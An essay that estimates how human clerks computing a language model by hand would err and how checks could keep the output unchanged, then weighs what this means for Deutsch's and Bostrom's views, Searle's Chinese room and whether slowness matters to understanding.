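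*Not All Errors Are Equal* estimates that checking only the attention output and shrinking tables would prevent 80% to 90% of the accuracy loss, with about 31% of the work of checking every table. Those tables account for 30% of the multiply-adds in GPT-1.

### Close scores and changed words

An error in the scores changes the next token only if it is larger than the top token's lead over the second. A lead of 1 nat means the top token is 2.7 times as likely as the second, and a lead of 4 nats means it is 55 times as likely.

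Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, measured the lead at 2.6 million tokens from three models. The median was between 4 and 19 nats, depending on the model. About 1% of leads were below 0.1 nats, and about 1 in 10,000 were below 0.001. For small leads, the share below a given size is proportional to that size, with a constant ρ between 0.06 and 0.17 per nat. An error that shifts the lead by Δ helps the second token only half the time, so:

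chance of a different token ≈ ½ × ρ × Δ

Making the arithmetic ten times as precise therefore makes changed tokens ten times as rare, but only exact agreement eliminates them.

Different computers running the same model get slightly different numbers. With sixteen-bit numbers, moving a model to another type of graphics chip shifted the lead by a median of 0.063 nats. For a shift of that size, the formula gives a 0.2% to 0.5% chance of a different token. The low end matches the 0.19% that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found when they changed only the batch size. Cooper and colleagues ran the same problems on three types of chip, always taking the top-scoring token, and between 31% and 100% of the problems gave different text on at least two of the chips.

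*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows one of these near-ties. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, "have" was ahead, at 46.65% to 46.64%. On one set of maths problems, changing the hardware set-up altered some part of over 90% of answers with a 16-bit format, compared with 2.2% with a 32-bit format. For models that reason at length, it could change the length of an answer by up to 9,000 tokens.

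A service can avoid such differences on a single type of chip by fixing the order of addition, as Thinking Machines did, but in one of the company's tests this increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42. Few services accept that delay, so requiring clerks to match every number would hold them to a stricter standard than most services apply to their computers.

(The prompt has to be identical too. Cooper and colleagues found that one model's standard prompt includes today's date, which changed the text in tests that ran past midnight. An office that takes years to write a reply would have to pick a date and keep it.)

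Every token after a changed one depends on it, but some changes matter more than others. *Not All Errors Are Equal* describes a test with faults at every fourth token of one maths answer. Accuracy stayed near 100% for most positions but fell by up to 10 percentage points at two. The researchers suspect that such positions hold the numbers used in the reasoning rather than words like "the".

This may also explain why LLaDA-8B tolerated noise better than Llama-3-8B. LLaDA is a diffusion model. It first fills in the words to which it gives the highest probability, instead of writing from left to right, and leaves near-ties until more of the text is in place. In smaller diffusion models, Feng and colleagues found that making a token final in the eighth round instead of at the start cut the mismatch in the text that followed from about 84% to between 27% and 30%. GPT-1 can't postpone a choice,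 so a clerk's mistake at a near-tie goes straight into the text.

### Sorting the clerks' mistakes

We can compare clerks' mistakes with the noise in analogue chips by estimating how far off a typical total would be. Suppose a share f of the products are wrong, each by s times its correct size. If the errors are independent and have random signs, then:

typical error in a total ≈ s × √f

This error is a share of the total's usual size. On the analogue chips, every product was off by about 15%, so f was 1, s was 0.15, and the totals were also off by about 15%. If clerks got the sign wrong in 1% of products, f would be 0.01, s would be 2, and the totals would be off by 20%.

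The table below divides up the mistakes in computing one GPT-1 token at a 1% error rate. The shares are guesses because the experiments on human arithmetic counted mistakes but didn't measure their size.

| Kind of mistake | Assumed share | Number | Typical error in a total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong digit that changes the total by 0.01 or less | 75% | 870,000 | under 1% |
| Wrong sign or missing product | 20% | 230,000 | up to 9% |
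| Mistake that changes the total by about 1 | 5% | 58,000 | 22% |

Together, these mistakes put a typical total off by about 24%. The first group is essentially harmless. Each mistake in the second group is harmless alone, but there are 230,000 of them and their effects add up. The third group is the smallest but causes most of the error.

An error of 24% is just below the 28% at which the model with 125 million parameters got 2% worse. GPT-1 might therefore write almost as well as usual with more than a million mistakes in every token, but this depends heavily on the guesses. If 0.5% of the mistakes were decimal points placed two places too far right, the typical error would rise to about 75%. Feng and colleagues also did the normalisation and softmax digitally, so their results don't show what happens when clerks get those steps wrong.

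Repeating any step that moves the running total by more than 0.5 would remove most of this risk. This check would catch nearly all of the mistakes in the third group, including forgotten carries, which leave a total that looks normal. It would miss a clerk writing 0.2 instead of 0.02, but that error is only 0.18, about as bad as a wrong sign. With the large mistakes gone, the typical error would fall to about 9%, well below the 15% that raised the small model's prediction error by less than 1%.

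The closest tested equivalent is *ReaLM*'s method, which uses checksums to estimate the size and number of errors and repeats a multiplication only when the errors are likely to matter. For one table in Llama-3-8B, it reduced the accuracy loss from 7.6 percentage points to 0.5.

Repeating a multiplication won't reveal that somebody miscopied an activation, so the clerk also has to check the activation against the sheet it came from. Some very large numbers are correct, including the activations produced by super weights, so the clerk should recalculate a suspicious number but never shrink it just because it looks too big.

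The rule probably isn't enough for a larger model. Llama-3-8B got 2% worse at maths with only 3% noise, and wrong signs and missing products alone would cause up to 9% noise. To bring that down to 3%, clerks would have to make these mistakes in no more than about one in 4,400 multiply-adds, a ninth of the assumed rate.

Checksums on groups of ten would easily catch enough mistakes to keep the quality of the text the same. If mistakes are independent, only one would remain in about 41,000 multiply-adds. Even if all the remaining mistakes were wrong signs, a typical total would be off by only 1%. An office could therefore skip the larger random checks and repeated voting that it would need to get every number right.

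The clerks could also use the final scores to decide which tokens to recalculate, accepting any token that leads by several nats and repeating only the close ones. Feng and colleagues found that noise reduced the correct token's average lead in a diffusion model by at most 0.54 nats. If clerks' mistakes shifted GPT-1's lead by half a nat, and the formula for near-ties still held at that size, 1.5% to 4% of tokens would change. A 50-token reply would then have a 53% to 89% chance of at least one different token. About 3% to 9% of tokens would have a lead below half a nat, so repeating each of those once would add less than a tenth to the work.

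## What the estimates show about many people standing in for one stronger mind

An office that checked its work well enough could write the same text as a language model. This seems to support the idea that enough ordinary people could do whatever a stronger mind does, given enough time. The physicist David Deutsch defended a version of that idea in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued against it in *Forms of Superintelligence*, a chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014).

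### Deutsch: people can understand anything

Deutsch was answering the astronomer Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond human understanding, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that if our brains lack speed or memory, computers can supply it, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If they lack something that no machine could supply, then part of the world can't be explained, and he considers that belief no better than an appeal to the supernatural. He concludes that other minds could be faster than ours or remember more, but couldn't understand anything that we could never understand.

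This claim is much stronger than Turing's point that a clerk with enough paper can carry out any program. A laptop can do that too, and Deutsch doesn't count a laptop as a person. He thinks people can create and understand explanations without limit. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) adds that our ancestors were "barely people" for most of the species' history, although there was nothing wrong with their brains.

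His argument is most convincing when the stronger mind can write down its theory. People could divide the text among specialists, test parts of it on computers and study it for generations. Anyone who thinks they would still fail has to explain what would stop them.

One possible answer is that somebody has to hold an explanation in their head to understand it. Bostrom notes that working memory holds about four or five items, and that people find it very hard to learn a category defined by a logical rule with only three or four terms. Paper can store thousands of terms, but somebody still has to see how they fit together. People often find simpler ways to express difficult theories, as Deutsch could reply, but nobody has shown that every true theory has a version simple enough for us.

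### Bostrom: some problems don't split

Bostrom thinks a mind could surpass ours by being faster, by combining many smaller minds, or by being better in quality. He compares a difference in quality to that between people and elephants. Elephants' brains probably have more raw computing power than ours, so our advantage must come largely from how our brains are built. He also mentions people with congenital amusia, who can't recognise simple tunes but are otherwise normal. If some talents need their own brain circuits, there may be talents that no human has.

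If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, a planet with a million times our population would have 700,000 of them alive at once, and Bostrom would call its civilisation superintelligent. Crowds do best at tasks that split into parts people can solve and check separately.

Bostrom doubts that a large group of ordinary people could solve problems in which every part depends on every other part. Marcel Proust wrote *In Search of Lost Time* alone, and Bostrom asks whether an office building full of hack writers could produce a novel as good. He concludes that some problems are probably beyond any group of ordinary people, however large.

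There is little evidence on how well crowds scale. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, points out that somebody who thinks ten times as fast would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching together would be only a bit faster than one. A commenter on the notes estimated that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, and blamed poor organisation. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries, which would make the drop weak evidence about crowds.

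### What "given enough time" covers

In an endnote, Bostrom accepts that an average person with unlimited scrap paper and unlimited time could carry out any computation that a superintelligence could. He says someone with an IQ of 85 could learn to do it, but presumably couldn't come up with general relativity. He is concerned with what a system can do with finite memory in a reasonable time.

People working by hand would take an unreasonable amount of time to do a model's reasoning. If a problem takes a model with 8 billion parameters a million tokens of reasoning, clerks with pens would need 97 billion work-years to do the same calculations. Even half a billion clerks with instant communication would need at least 23 hours per token. Since the tokens have to be written one after another, the answer would take them 2,600 years, working day and night. If the clerks ran Kimi K3 and sent their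 results by a postal service that took a day per delivery, it would take 1.5 million years.

In principle, a crowd could eventually compute whatever a program computes. Mistakes don't prevent this, because people can check the work, though checking multiplies the labour by somewhere between 1.6 and 16. But people who say "given enough time" rarely have 2,600 years in mind, and that estimate assumes a small model and unrealistically good conditions.

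The amount of labor also doesn't show that the model has a stronger mind than the clerks. One GPT-1 token takes 81 work-years at five seconds per multiply-add, yet almost any clerk could write a better sentence in a minute. Dennett's *Fast Thinking* (1987) cites an estimate that the brain performs 10^15 operations per second. At five seconds per operation, a crowd would need about 700 million work-years to work through one second of an ordinary person's thinking, even though everyone in the crowd can think that fast unaided.

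Hand calculation gets around Bostrom's obstacle because a problem that doesn't otherwise split into parts still splits into multiply-adds once a program is solving it. If a model were generating a great novel, a clerk could check each multiplication without knowing that the output was a novel. Bostrom's definition of a collective intelligence excludes this case, since it covers people working together as intelligent agents, not as parts of computing hardware. His claim about crowds therefore still holds for people who think for themselves, but for people running someone else's program it holds only because the work takes too long.

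Deutsch's side can fairly reply that nobody would do this by hand. People would build a computer, as they have, and pay less than a cent for a short answer that would take clerks millions of work-years. Computers were part of Deutsch's argument from the start. Bostrom agrees with much of this. He says if people can eventually build a superintelligence, whatever it can do is also within our "indirect reach".

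However, the reply changes the claim, because people who build a machine that runs a stronger mind have acquired one rather than stood in for it. Deutsch and Bostrom would still disagree about whether people could understand what the machine found. Hand calculation can't settle that disagreement, because a clerk could do multiply-adds for forty years without learning what the answer was about.

### Whose ability it is

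Suppose the office runs a model that writes a proof none of the clerks can follow. It would be strange to say that the clerks had proved the theorem. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argues more broadly that running the right program is never enough for understanding. In his Chinese room, a man follows a program's rules and gives answers as good as a native speaker's without understanding a word of Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing that the man lacks, so Searle concludes that it doesn't understand Chinese either.

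The most common objection, known as the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book and the paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules, do all the calculations in his head and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

The computer scientist John McCarthy replied in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) by calling the man Mr. Hyde and the process in his head Dr. Jekyll. Everyone agrees that Hyde doesn't understand Chinese. McCarthy thought Jekyll does, if the process meets certain other conditions for understanding. Searle had already rejected this kind of answer, arguing that the part of the man that handles Chinese knows only that one squiggle follows another, while the part that speaks English knows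 that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers.

This man would have to memorise GPT-1's 117 million parameters, which contain about 2.4 billion bits when printed to six decimal places. Bostrom cites an estimate, based on how fast people learn and forget, that an adult's memory holds about one billion bits. (If every synapse stored one bit, the limit would be about 10^15.) Such a man need not be possible for Searle's argument to work, but we would need to be sure what he would understand, and we have no experience of anyone remotely like him.

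Anatoly Dneprov's story "The Game", translated into English in hardproblem.ru's *A Russian Chinese Room story antedating Searle's 1980 discussion* (2018), had made a similar argument with a crowd in 1961. A professor asks 1,400 young mathematicians to sit in rows in a Moscow stadium, do simple operations on binary numbers and pass on the results. They work for four hours. The next day he tells them that they acted as a Soviet computer called Ural and translated a sentence from Portuguese, which none of them speaks. The last word came out as "ekkedt" instead of "effort", apparently because a student got tired and left early.

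The narrator handles about 75 numbers. If everyone did the same, the translation took about 105,000 steps. One GPT-1 token takes 116 million multiply-adds, so at that pace the mathematicians would need to meet every Sunday for 21 years to produce a single token.

The professor says that the game proves machines can't think. Golovin, one of the mathematicians, objects that nobody expects a single neuron to have thoughts, because a thought is the joint product of many neurons. The professor jokes that the air must then have been full of "machine superthoughts", but this doesn't answer the objection. The game shows only that no individual participant understood the translation, and the group as a whole might still have understood it.

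We can attribute the ability to the weights without settling that dispute. An office with all new clerks would still produce the same text, whereas the same clerks would produce different text if the office replaced its volumes of weights with those of another model. The clerks serve as hardware, and they match the model's output only in the sense that they carry out the calculations that produce it.

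Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, reaches a similar conclusion about Searle's room. A Chinese speaker could ask the room to multiply any two numbers, and no finite book can list every answer, so the book must contain a general method. Choi defines a system as knowing a subject if it can give an unlimited number of correct answers while its description stays the same size. By this definition, the rule book knows arithmetic regardless of who follows its rules. The definition covers only subjects in which we can specify what a correct answer is, and it does not address consciousness. Searle could accept that the book gives correct answers and still deny that it understands them.

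### Whether slowness matters

A clerk works billions of times more slowly than a computer, but Searle held that speed has nothing to do with understanding. Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, answered by imagining a critic of James Clerk Maxwell's 1860s suggestion that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The critic has a man wave a magnet up and down in a dark room. According to Maxwell's theory, this produces electromagnetic waves, but the room stays dark, so the critic concludes that such waves can't be light.

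The critic is wrong because the magnet does make waves, but the man moves it about 10^15 times too slowly for anyone to see them. Someone who looks around an office of clerks and feels sure that nothing in it understands English could be making the same mistake.

The story weakens Searle's argument, but it doesn't show that the office understands anything. Nobody has an instrument that detects understanding, as physicists do for slow waves. The Churchlands agree with Searle that the room doesn't understand Chinese. They object only that he assumes without proof that following rules for symbols could never produce meaning.

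Searle also imagined a gymnasium full of people connected like a network of neurons. Churchland and Churchland calculate that copying a human brain this way, with one person for each neuron and a child to run along each connection, would take at least 10^14 people, more than 10,000 times the Earth's population. They would expect such a crowd to think, though very slowly, if it copied the brain faithfully. The office with one worker for every product of an 8-billion-parameter language model needed far fewer people, 525 million.

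Dennett takes slowness more seriously. He imagines two systems that run the same program, one of them a million times slower and made of beer cans and string. Only the fast one could steer a body through the real world, and he thinks this could be a reason to call it a mind. Speed matters relative to the surroundings, so in a universe where everything that mattered happened a hundred times more slowly, a mind could slow down by the same factor and lose nothing.

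How much this matters for the clerks depends on the task. A storm warning is worthless if it arrives after the storm, and a conversation is hardly possible if the first word takes a year and a half. But a correct proof is still correct if it takes 2,600 years to finish. Dennett's argument shows that a slow crowd can't replace a mind that has to act in the world. It has much less force against a crowd working on a mathematical problem whose answer will still interest someone when it arrives.

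Aaronson (2011) argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that how efficiently something can be computed matters to philosophy, as well as whether it can be computed at all, including in the debate about whether programs can think. Complexity theory studies how much time and memory problems require, and especially how quickly those requirements grow with the size of the problem.

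An office of clerks and a table listing a reply to every possible conversation are both possible in principle, but the table would not fit in the universe. Choi calculates that a table for conversations of 100 words, with a vocabulary of 10,000, needs 10^400 entries, while the observable universe has about 10^80 atoms. Doubling the length to 200 words squares the number of entries, to 10^800, but only about doubles the clerks' work, which with GPT-1 is about 11,000 work-years for 100 words.

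The clerks are slower than a computer by an enormous factor. Because that factor doesn't grow as the text gets longer, it matters little in complexity theory, but in practice people don't live long enough to finish the work.

### Finding the weights by hand

The clerks also need the books of weights, and somebody has to find the numbers to print in them. Choi points out that Searle never asks where the rule book came from, and says that someone had to understand Chinese to write it. People wrote the text that a language model learns from, but its weights come from training and nobody chose them.

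Training takes far more arithmetic than running the finished model. *Large Language Models explained briefly* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024) estimates that someone doing a billion additions and multiplications every second would need well over 100 million years to train the largest models. That is more than 3 × 10^24 operations, or about 1.6 × 10^24 multiply-adds. The table compares this with Llama 3.1 405B, a large model released that year.

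| Job | Work-years at 5 seconds | Work-years at 87 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| One token from Llama 3.1 405B | 280,000 | 4.9 million |
| 500 tokens from Llama 3.1 405B | 140 million | 2.4 billion |
| Training one of the largest models of 2024 | at least 1.1 × 10^18 | at least 1.9 × 10^19 |

Training by hand would take about as much labour as producing four trillion tokens. If everyone alive worked on it full-time at five seconds per multiply-add, it would take about 130 million years, not counting any time spent checking. Much of the work would also have to be done in order, because each adjustment to the parameters starts from the result of the previous one.

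People contributed a great deal to the result. Sanderson and Sun estimate that one person reading nonstop would need more than 2,600 years to get through the text used to train GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. Deutsch's reply also applies here, since people built the machines that turned such text into weights. But an office with only pencils would have to get its weights from someone who owned such a machine.
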